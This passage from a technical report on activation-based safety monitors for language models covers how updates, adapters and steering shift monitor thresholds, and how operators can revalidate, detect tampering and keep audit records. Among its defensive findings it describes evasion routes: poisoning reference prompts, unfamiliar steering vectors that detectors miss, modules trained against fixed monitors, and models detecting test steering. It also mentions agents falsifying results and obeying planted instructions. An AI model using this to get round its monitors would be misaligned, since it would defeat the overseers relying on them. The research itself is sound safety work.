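| +1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |

The downward shift is easier to overlook, because staff would notice 1,500 alarms a day but might mistake a drop to one or two for an improvement.

With a looser threshold, the same upward shift would multiply the false alarm rate by less. If the company accepted 5 percent false alarms, the rate would rise to 37 percent, about seven times the target instead of fifteen.

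### How often adapters damage a monitor's ranking

Most experiments on this problem change the model's weights, with adapters or updates, rather than adding a vector while the model runs. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear monitors on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instructions, refusals and removing personal data from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, which runs on a quantised model, trained for refusals.

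Three of the monitors were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, respectively. The fourth was trained to distinguish requests that a model should refuse from ones that only sound dangerous. Each monitor read the final token of the prompt. Duan tried six layers and trained five versions of each monitor on different samples of the data. Duan planned 2,880 tests but ran 2,520, because some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available. A drop in AUROC counted as large if it was at least 0.05, and a monitor counted as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

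| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation of the whole model, 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of the weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

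Separate and merged adapters damaged nearly the same monitors, so keeping an adapter separate from the weights didn't protect them. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is less clear. The QLoRA figure comes from a refusal adapter alone, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters with different purposes, so part of the gap may come from what the adapters learned.

Monitors for personal data had large drops most often, in 57 percent of tests. The rate was 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for requests that a model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuned conditions trained the model on personal data, which may explain some of the difference. But the refusal adapters did little harm to the monitor for requests that a model should refuse, so training on a behaviour doesn't always damage the monitor for it.

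These percentages are shares of a test grid built from two models and a few adapters, so they aren't the probability that the next adapter will damage a particular monitor. They are still high enough to justify checking the monitors each time an adapter is added.

Updating a model usually preserves the information that a monitor needs. In 42 tests, Duan trained new monitors on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. The updated models' activations still separated the two groups of requests, but along a different direction from the one the old monitors used.

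That makes a less expensive repair possible, called realignment. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns new activations into old ones. The frozen monitor then reads the translated activations:

s = w·(A h(new)) + b

Duan tried this in 216 tests. In 105 of them the monitor didn't need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. The typical result was much better. The personal-data monitors, for example, returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random maps and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the monitors worse, so the improvement came from a real correspondence between the two models.

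Duan also trained a predictor that ranks monitors by their risk of a large drop before anyone tests them. When only 30 percent of the cases could be checked, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than choosing them with a lookup table of past averages. The predictor helps decide what to test first but doesn't replace the test.

### What happens at a fixed threshold

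The worked example would have passed all of Duan's criteria, because its AUROC never changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested for this problem directly. They trained monitors for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, replaced the model with a later public version and kept both the monitor and the threshold. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some of the results were:

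| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.06 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
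| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first of these, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 tests. (The table gives the ratio of the two rates as 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged it over 1,000 random splits of the data.) False alarms at least doubled in ten tests and stayed within a factor of two in seven. In the remaining test, shown in the last row of the table, false alarms almost disappeared, but the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before. None of the 18 tests would have shown a problem under Duan's criteria.

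The extra alarms can affect some users much more than others. XSTest, a public test set, includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. At a middle layer of Mistral, the first update in the table raised the monitor's flag rate on these prompts from 5 to 48 percent.

Most of the damage occurred in updates from a base model, which only continues text, to a chat model. In that group, which also includes the Llama version change, false alarms at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the other group, mostly updates between chat models, the false alarm rate doubled or halved in three of nine. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because they gave the chat models in the first group plain text without their usual formatting and hadn't chosen that group's updates by a fixed rule.

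They also trained LoRA adapters on Mistral. After only 25 training steps, an adapter trained on safety data raised the monitor's false alarm rate at the worst layer to 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times for one trained on general instructions. Longer training didn't make this worse. Each result comes from a single training run, but operators who add an adapter to make a model safer may be wrong to assume that the monitor will benefit too.

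Replacing the linear monitor with a small neural network hardly helped. The network's false alarms at least doubled in seven of the nine tests in the first group, compared with eight for the linear monitor.

A shift in all scores explains only part of these changes. Before the second group of tests, Shire and Kim predicted in writing that the new average and spread of the harmless scores would account for the change in false alarms. Using both gave the right answer to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, while using the average alone did so in 46. In the worked example, raising every score by 1 standard deviation would give 9 percent false alarms, and also widening the spread by a fifth would give 13 percent. A steering vector that writes at the monitor's layer doesn't change the spread, so its effect is easier to correct than an adapter's.

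Shire and Kim tried two versions of realignment. Both preserved the ranking, by a standard that Shire and Kim adapted from Duan's. With a ridge map, which allows any linear change but keeps its coefficients small, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it missed by that much in 13 of 27. The false-alarm rate depends on the highest 1 percent of scores for harmless inputs, so a small error in the map can change the rate a lot while hardly affecting the ranking.

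A simpler repair worked better. They scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1 percent of them. In all nine tests of the first group, the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts was then between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. But the new threshold doesn't restore detection. For the Mistral update in the first row, the monitor caught 35 percent of harmful prompts with the new threshold, down from 40 percent before the update.

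### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Duan tests whether harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, while Shire and Kim measure how many harmless requests exceed the old threshold. A monitor can pass either test and fail the other. Duan also recorded how many harmful requests a monitor catches at false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 percent, but not the false-alarm rate at the old threshold after the update. Duan's report that realignment repaired every monitor therefore means that the monitors again scored harmful requests above harmless ones, and the operator may still need to set a new threshold.

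The results on realignment are compatible. None of Shire and Kim's monitors had lost enough AUROC to need repair by Duan's standard, so Shire and Kim couldn't test whether realignment restores a damaged ranking. Their map may also differ from Duan's, because Duan doesn't specify how to fit it.

The median drop in AUROC under LoRA was 0.037 for Duan and about 0.009 for Shire and Kim, who say they can't explain the difference because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differ. One possible reason is that Duan's monitors used the final token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that identified a text's author carried over from base to chat models with little loss when they read the text itself, but only partly when they read the last position, where the answer begins. Another possible reason is that Shire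 and Kim chose the best layer for each model, whereas Duan's figures cover six layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.11.

The two studies offer operators compatible advice. Duan's results justify checking the ranking after any fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim's results justify checking the threshold even when the ranking is intact.

### Evidence from other changed models

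Several other studies find that probes' rankings of prompts are robust. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to chat and reasoning models built on them. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.053, and the largest changes were improvements. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, which is 87 percent at 30 degrees. The probes moved to the reasoning models kept 88 to 98 percent. But the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so the good AUROC doesn't show that they are usable at their default threshold.

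It may be better to train a monitor on a chat model than on its base model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for whether a model recognises a test across the training stages of the OLMo models. The directions from the later stages were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 to 0.83. Shire and Kim's false-alarm rates show a similar pattern. For OLMo 2, the rate rose 5.9-fold from the base model to the first chat version, then hardly changed over the next two steps. The first step also changed the prompt format, which may explain some of the rise.

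Similarity scores can't replace testing the monitor. In the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the centred kernel alignment between the two models never fell below 0.99, yet the monitor's false alarms tripled. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) shows that under some conditions, even a cosine similarity of 0.996 between two directions isn't evidence that an update preserved the original direction.

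A monitor's confidence isn't a reliable sign that it still works, either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated drift of about one degree by adding small random changes to the vectors that a safety classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14 percent. Tsatsos measured much larger rotations in real models with almost no loss, so random noise probably overstates the damage from a typical update.

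Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make monitors less dependent on one model. They describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of reference inputs instead of using the raw activations. Their monitors kept more of their performance after model updates than standard monitors. They could also work on independently trained models, but occasionally failed even when the other model's activations contained the information they needed.

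### Direct tests under steering

Very few experiments test a monitor while someone is steering the model. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports one that steered Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies requests as safe or harmful. The steering vector pointed from less explicit to more explicit versions of the same harmful requests. Before steering, Qwen3Guard flagged 26 percent of a set of less explicit requests. Adding the vector, scaled to half the average distance between the two versions' activations, raised this to 91 percent without changing the text. Random vectors of the same length left it at 26 to 28 percent.

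The researchers then removed the part of the vector along the direction the guard uses for harm. At the same strength, the guard still flagged 57 percent. A vector can therefore change a monitor's decision even if it is at right angles to the main direction the monitor reads, as long as further layers follow. Steering made the guard stricter in this test, but a vector that pushes the other way might hide requests from it. The test covered only one guard and one kind of vector.

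Steering can also worsen the ranking. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), a study of picture frames that steer an image-reading model, a frame trained to make the model comply cut the AUROC of the refusal direction from 0.99 to 0.55.

Evidence from adapters is relevant to steering because a small change in weights acts much like a shift in activations. Shire and Kim also simulated an attack that added a fixed vector along the monitor's own direction, at the layer it reads, and the AUROC stayed the same, as the formula for a linear monitor predicts. But their main results, like Duan's, come from updated models, and neither study tested a controller or a merged cache. The damage rates they report therefore don't apply directly to steering vectors, controllers or merged caches, and an operator has to measure the effect of each one.

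### Revalidating the monitor

The insurance company should repeat the following check whenever it changes the host model, a module, a write point or a steering strength, and whenever the supplier changes its model.

1. Before the change, collect at least 1,000 honest conversations that resemble current traffic, and have staff confirm that they are honest. Collect fraudulent ones too, covering every kind of fraud the monitor should catch. Keep both sets away from anyone who supplies a module.
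2. Run both sets through the complete system with every module active, and repeat this without the modules.
3. Count the alarms at the existing threshold. Record the false-alarm rate, the share of fraud caught for each kind of fraud, and the AUROC.
4. If the AUROC has held up but the false-alarm rate has moved, choose a new threshold on the honest conversations.
5. If the AUROC has fallen, realign or retrain the monitor, and then choose a new threshold.
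6. Measure both rates again on conversations that played no part in these repairs.

The detection rate needs to be measured separately, because a small change in the threshold can greatly affect it. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when AI agents falsify results. The probe caught 56.8 percent of cases at a 2 percent false-alarm rate, but only 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate.

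If a module is active for only some requests, the company needs one threshold for when the module is on and another for when it is off. In the worked example, the correct threshold with the module on is 3.63, but that threshold would catch only 27 percent of harmful requests with the module off.

The number of independent harmless cases, such as honest conversations, limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. Gao calculates that guaranteeing a rate of at most 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes at least 59 cases, and a 1 percent limit takes 299. The same arithmetic applies to refusal tests with no failures. Several messages from one conversation don't count as independent cases. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be set at the highest harmless score, and the monitor may then detect little. On one benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent cases, too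 few even for a 10 percent limit, and so set no threshold.

Even 1,000 conversations give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1 percent, a new sample of that size will usually contain between 4 and 17 false alarms, so a count of 15 is weak evidence of a problem, while 150 is conclusive. Shire and Kim also tested a formula that estimates the new rate from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores. In their first group of updates, it detected 92 percent of the cases where false alarms had doubled or halved and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. Counting the alarms directly worked about as well. A check based on AUROC detected only 2 percent of those changes.

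### Contaminated reference prompts

Resetting the threshold is safe only if the harmless prompts really are harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1 percent false-alarm target, about ten may trigger an alarm. If ten of the prompts are actually harmful and score very high, they use up all ten allowed alarms, and the new threshold ends up above the scores of every harmless prompt and most harmful ones. Shire and Kim simulated this with an attacker who could write to the stored set and knew how the updated model would score each prompt. The monitor then caught between 0.6 and 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. Even five harmful prompts in the stored set lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points in some of the models.

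Contamination can also happen by accident if the company takes its reference conversations from live traffic that contains undetected fraud. Shire and Kim tested a method that adjusts the threshold using unlabelled traffic. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1 to 5 percent between the old sample and the new one, detection fell to between 21 and 32 percent. The company should have staff review the stored conversations, record a hash of the set and restrict who can change it. Measuring detection on a separate set of known fraud would also expose the problem, because almost none of it would trigger an alarm.

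The stored set also has to resemble current customers' prompts. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a threshold that had been reset on harmless prompts from a different population missed its target.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) confirms that people can also defeat a fixed monitor by training a module against it. In that study, newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness in the model's activations, so an operator with doubts about a module should train a new monitor with the module attached. Secret test prompts also help. In one set of deliberately altered models, Shire and Kim checked 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category of harm and found all eight cases in which detection of a category had fallen by at least 10 points. They designed the check after seeing those models, and no attacker had tried to get around it.

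## Detecting an unexpected change while the model runs

The monitors in the last section are built to detect harmful content, and a module can shift their scores without anyone noticing, so an operator may want a separate alarm for unexpected changes to the activations. Suppose someone swaps the insurance company's bullet-point vector and the conversations still read normally. The company could measure the activations with an outside detector, ask the model whether anything is unusual, or use a tool that turns activations into text. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with steering vectors.

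### The matched filter

Activations differ from request to request even when nobody interferes, so a detector has to separate a write from ordinary variation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, analyse this with the matched filter, a standard method from signal processing. If the operator suspects that someone may add αv at a certain layer, the score is

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ(x))

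Here μ(x) is the activation expected for the input x, and the matrix Σ describes how activations normally vary around it. Subtracting μ(x) removes the part of the activation that can be predicted from the input. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and multiplying by v measures how much of the remainder points in the suspected direction. If the variation follows a normal distribution with the same Σ for every input, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more writes in that direction.

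The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of standard deviations by which the write moves the score:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Detection rises steeply with this ratio:

| SNR | Writes caught at 5% false alarms | Writes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

In the two-number model, suppose the first number usually varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the second, independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding 1 to the first number gives an SNR of 0.5, and adding 1 to the second gives an SNR of 2. The two writes are the same size, but the second is much easier to detect. A check of size alone, like the cache check in an earlier section, doesn't measure this difference.

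A filter tuned to v does badly if the actual write is αu, in some other direction. The score then moves by only

c · α√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

standard deviations, where c is the cosine similarity between u and v after rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. A write with an SNR of 4 for its own filter has an effective SNR of 1 for a filter with c = 0.25, so detection at 5 percent false alarms falls from 99 to 26 percent. In the two-number example, a filter for the first number can't detect any write to the second.

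An operator who doesn't suspect a particular direction can add up the squared deviations in all directions. This covers every possible write but includes the noise from all 4,096 numbers. Under the same assumptions, catching 95 percent of writes at a 5 percent false-alarm rate then requires an SNR of almost 18, compared with 3.3 for a filter tuned to the right direction. Running 20 separate filters is a good compromise. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5 percent, each filter can have a rate of only about 0.26 percent, which raises the required SNR to 4.4.

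The expected activation μ(x) is hard to estimate, but the operator can sometimes compute it. Apart from rounding, a model's input determines its activations, so the operator can run the same tokens through a trusted copy with only the approved modules attached and compare the results. A difference larger than rounding error reveals an unapproved write, whatever its direction. This roughly doubles the computation for each request checked. It can't expose a harmful cache from the supplier, because there is no trusted version of that cache to compare against. It also can't expose a change that arrives with the input, such as a manipulated picture, because the trusted copy would compute the same altered activations.

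### Detecting manipulated pictures

Pictures are therefore a useful test for a detector that is given only directions. *SteeringFrames* tests a defense on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, using manipulated picture frames that steered the model. The detector measured how far the activation at the last prompt token extended along one direction. It raised an alarm if the result fell outside the range seen with ordinary frames, allowing 5 percent false alarms. This detector is simpler than a matched filter because it uses neither Σ nor a separate baseline for each request.

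On 96 new prompts, a detector for the direction that a frame targeted raised an alarm in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the frame. Detectors for random directions had median alarm rates of 6 to 49 percent. Detectors for other character traits often raised alarms too, because the directions for these traits overlap (cosine similarities of 0.12 to 0.48). Monitoring a short list of known harmful directions may therefore also catch some related ones. With a frame of random noise, the detectors raised an alarm on at most 7 percent of prompts, so they were responding to the steering rather than to odd-looking pixels.

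The frames were not trained to evade these detectors, so an attacker who knows about the detectors could probably evade them better. A harm monitor cannot replace these detectors, because harmful requests looked harmless under the frame from the last section that cut the refusal direction's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.55.

### Asking the model

Asking the model whether its activations have changed requires no list of suspected directions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report such a change. He computed a vector for each of 50 random words by taking the model's activation after a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, while adding a word's vector to its activations. An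 answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the models in public use never reported one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3 percent. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. The model reported random vectors less often, detecting only 9 of 100 even at four times the strength that suited the word vectors.

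Detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 42 percent of the time with an injection and 20 percent without one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. Operators therefore shouldn't expect a model to give an unprompted warning during ordinary work.

Writing into the activations can also change what the model reports. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model was more likely to call the word intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason. An attacker who controls the activations may be able to make the model say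 it intended an output that the attacker forced.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) again found moderate detection rates and no false positives, this time across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was in its trained role as an assistant. Lindsey is also an author, so this isn't an independent replication.

### Training a model to report steering

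Models can learn to do this far more reliably. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained LoRA adapters for seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 new concepts. For five of the models, they also measured how often steering produced a particular wrong answer to a factual question:

| Model | Injections reported, before → after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after training |
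|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

In the main test, none of the trained models reported an injection when nothing had been injected, but Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 percent in a separate test with different injection positions. Gemma's detection rate rose with injection strength much as the matched filter predicts, from 0 percent at α = 0.5 to 56 percent at α = 1 and 94 percent at α = 2.

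The trained models also missed unfamiliar directions, as a matched filter would. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for Gemma in several other ways and scaled them to the same length. Gemma reported 91 percent of vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was 0.86. For two kinds with a similarity of 0.29, it reported 1 and 3 percent. It reported no random vectors, but this is weaker evidence because its training had included random vectors with "no injection" as the correct answer. An attacker could use unfamiliar vectors to avoid detection if they still steer the model effectively.

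The adapter that let Gemma detect changes also removed much of the model's general ability. Gemma's score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.9 to 51.1 percent, and its score on school arithmetic fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Running the adapter at 90 percent of its strength kept detection at 100 percent in one test and raised the arithmetic score to 33.2 percent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa call this a favourable setting, but a model that still scores about 50 points lower in arithmetic is of little use to an insurance company. The Qwen models lost less of their general ability.

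As the table shows, reporting the steering did not help the models resist it. Wrong answers increased partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering, while the original models often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the targeted answer. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent.

Without steering, the trained Qwen 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests, compared with 1 percent for the original, so the training itself had weakened refusals. A strong compliance vector raised the rate by 32 points for the trained model, to 55 percent, and by 18 points for the original, to 19 percent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the model's report of a change never feeds back into the computation in a way that could correct the answer. An operator who trains a model to report such changes needs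 to repeat all the refusal tests and have another component stop the answer after a report.

### Safety tests that use steering

Some safety tests use steering. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so testers sometimes add a vector that suppresses this recognition. They then treat the model's behaviour as a guide to what it would do after release, which assumes that the model can't detect the steering. If it can, the steering becomes another clue that it is in a test, and good behaviour is only weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

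It is unclear how serious this is for current models. In the experiments above, models without special training rarely detected an injection unless the prompt told them what to look for. None of the trained models used its detection to behave strategically, and they were easier to steer. But the training took only about four hours on one data-centre GPU. A model that reports nothing may also still have detected an injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite 2026 work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found signs of detection inside an open model, but the model's last layers suppressed those signs before it answered.

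Testers can check whether a model notices steering by explaining to it that steering is possible, asking about it with and without the vector, and comparing the answers. They should also repeat the behavioural test with random vectors of the same length. If those change the model's behaviour in the same way, the model may be reacting to the disturbance itself. Training a model to report steering will probably make steering-based tests of that model less trustworthy.

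### Turning activations into words

A natural language autoencoder tries to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, without relying on the model to report on itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z.
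2. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the estimate as accurate as possible.

With R for the reconstructor, training minimises

average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Before this stage, both copies are trained on text summaries written by another language model, since otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished copies explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Because the formula measures only distance, a small write that strongly affects refusals could fall into the part they miss.

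The descriptions can reveal things that the transcript doesn't show. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests. In 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, the model's answers never mentioned it. Testers can also rewrite test questions to sound more realistic instead of steering the model, which lowered this measure or left it unchanged in all eleven tests where the researchers tried it.

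When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards recognising tests, more descriptions of its activations mentioned testing, and fewer did when they steered it the other way. The descriptions therefore change in response to writes, which can help or hinder an operator looking for tampering. A description covers the activation after the write and doesn't show where each part came from. If a module suppresses a warning sign in the activations, the sign also disappears from the description.

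### A test on agents that use tools

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, October 2026) compared activations, descriptions and plain text on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle emails, calendars and files, some of which contain instructions planted by an attacker. The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 7B in 280 cases. In 40 there was no attack, in 99 the agent ignored the planted instruction, and in 141 it chose a harmful action, such as sending an email to the attacker.

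Sinha separates two things that a monitor might detect: whether a planted instruction is present, and whether the agent is going to obey it. A probe trained in the usual way, on harmful cases against all others, raised an alarm before every one of the 141 harmful actions. But it also did so in all 99 cases where the agent ignored the instruction, and in 18 of the 40 without an attack. It had mostly learned to recognise attacks. To predict obedience, Sinha retrained the monitors on attacked cases alone and let them use only the steps before the action. The figures are AUROCs:

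| What the monitor reads | Is a planted instruction present? | Will the agent obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 | 0.853 |
| Visible text, using word statistics | 0.79–0.91 | 0.855 |
| Descriptions from an autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.570 |
| The model's own forecast, without training | 0.985 | 0.615 |

A basic text classifier that counts words and word pairs predicted obedience as well as the activation monitor did. A study that compares a probe only with a weaker text monitor may therefore overstate the benefit of using activations. On user tasks absent from training, the two were still close, at 0.795 for activations and 0.780 for text. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results. Neither monitor was accurate enough to block actions by itself. When set to catch 90 percent of harmful cases, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 34 percent of the other attacked cases, and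 the text classifier did so in 39 percent.

Activations were better than text for recognising that an attack was present. In a new setting (travel bookings), the most stable activation probe was also better than text at predicting whether the model would obey the attack (0.837 against 0.717), though with only 15 harmful cases. With new wordings of the attack, text was a slightly better predictor. Activations matter most when there is no useful text, as with agents that exchange caches. For agents that call tools, an exact check is possible once the call is visible. A rule that forbids certain tools catches every forbidden call before it runs.

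The descriptions predicted obedience poorly. Writing three descriptions of each activation instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.704, so some of the loss was due to chance variation. Sinha used a single autoencoder for a small model, and larger ones may keep more of the relevant information.

### Fluent descriptions and faithful ones

In one of Sinha's cases, the user asked for the date of the next yoga class, and a planted instruction told the agent to send an email. The descriptions mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appeared nowhere in the input. A keyword classifier labeled the case harmless. An auditor who read only the descriptions would have seen a plausible account of a different task.

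Tong and Yu (2026) call this danger the white-box illusion in *Bypass Observation*, a conceptual paper without experiments. They argue that readability and faithfulness are independent, and that a fluent misreading can do more harm than an obviously noisy one. Autoencoder training supports their concern, since a description only has to help the reconstructor. One autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose training started from implausible descriptions, recovered activations almost as accurately as normal versions, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

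Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true.

An experiment can at least show whether the model uses what a description mentions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a poem with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description of its activations to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The poem's ending changed to match about half the time. This is good evidence for that description, but each important claim needs a separate experiment.

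An operator can also test its staff by giving them descriptions from runs with and without a known harmful vector, in random order, and asking them to pick out the altered runs. If they do no better than chance, descriptions from this tool shouldn't count as evidence that the system is unaltered.

### What to run on live traffic

The insurance company can run outside detectors on every token because they add little computation. Twenty filters on Llama 3 8B take about 82,000 multiplications per token, while the model takes about 8 billion. Each filter should target a direction that would matter if someone wrote along it, such as refusal or the promotion of the company's own products. The filters have the same weakness as other monitors when an approved module changes the activations, so they need new thresholds after each update.

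Asking the model whether it notices anything unusual works better as a scheduled check, with every module attached and a prompt explaining that steering is possible. A new report of something unusual is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Written descriptions of activations take too much computation for routine use, since a model as large as the host may have to generate hundreds of tokens about a single activation. They are more useful after an alarm, when staff need ideas about what changed and can test them by rerunning the conversation with one module removed at a time.

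## Keeping records that an auditor can check

An operator can rerun an old conversation with one module removed at a time only if it has kept everything the rerun needs. Suppose the insurance company's assistant wrote in March that a customer's policy didn't cover a burst pipe, and she complains in September. Since March, the company has lowered the strength of the bullet-point vector, the contractor has retrained the adapter and the supplier has replaced its model. The transcript contains the question and the answer, but not which modules were active or what they wrote into the model's activations.

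### What the record has to contain

An auditor has to be able to start the system as it was in March and give it the same input:

| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version and hash of the host model, each module and the server software | To run the same files and detect a swap |
| Write point and strength of each module | The same vector can act differently at another layer or strength |
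| The exact tokens the host model received, including the system prompt | A prompt rebuilt from memory may differ |
| Inputs from outside, such as a photograph or the supplier's cache | The company can't compute them again |
| Random seed and sampling settings | To repeat the choice of each token |
| Type and number of GPUs, number format | They affect rounding |
| The monitor's version, its score and its threshold at the time | The same score may have raised an alarm in March but not in September |

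Most of these entries change only when the company changes the system, so the server can store them once per configuration in a manifest and add the manifest's hash to each conversation's log. The company will have to write this code itself, since the steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited keep no operation logs and check no signatures. The log should go to a separate machine, because a module with access to the server's files could rewrite it. A keyed hash, like the one that protects a cache in transit, would reveal later changes to the log.

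Sinha labelled every stored activation by whether it came from the exact text the model had seen or from a prompt rebuilt from saved fields, because a rebuilt prompt can produce a signal that was absent from the original. Keeping a manifest for each run also revealed that some early prompts had mistakenly included the agent's proposed action, which made the monitors look better than they were.

### Replaying a case with one module off

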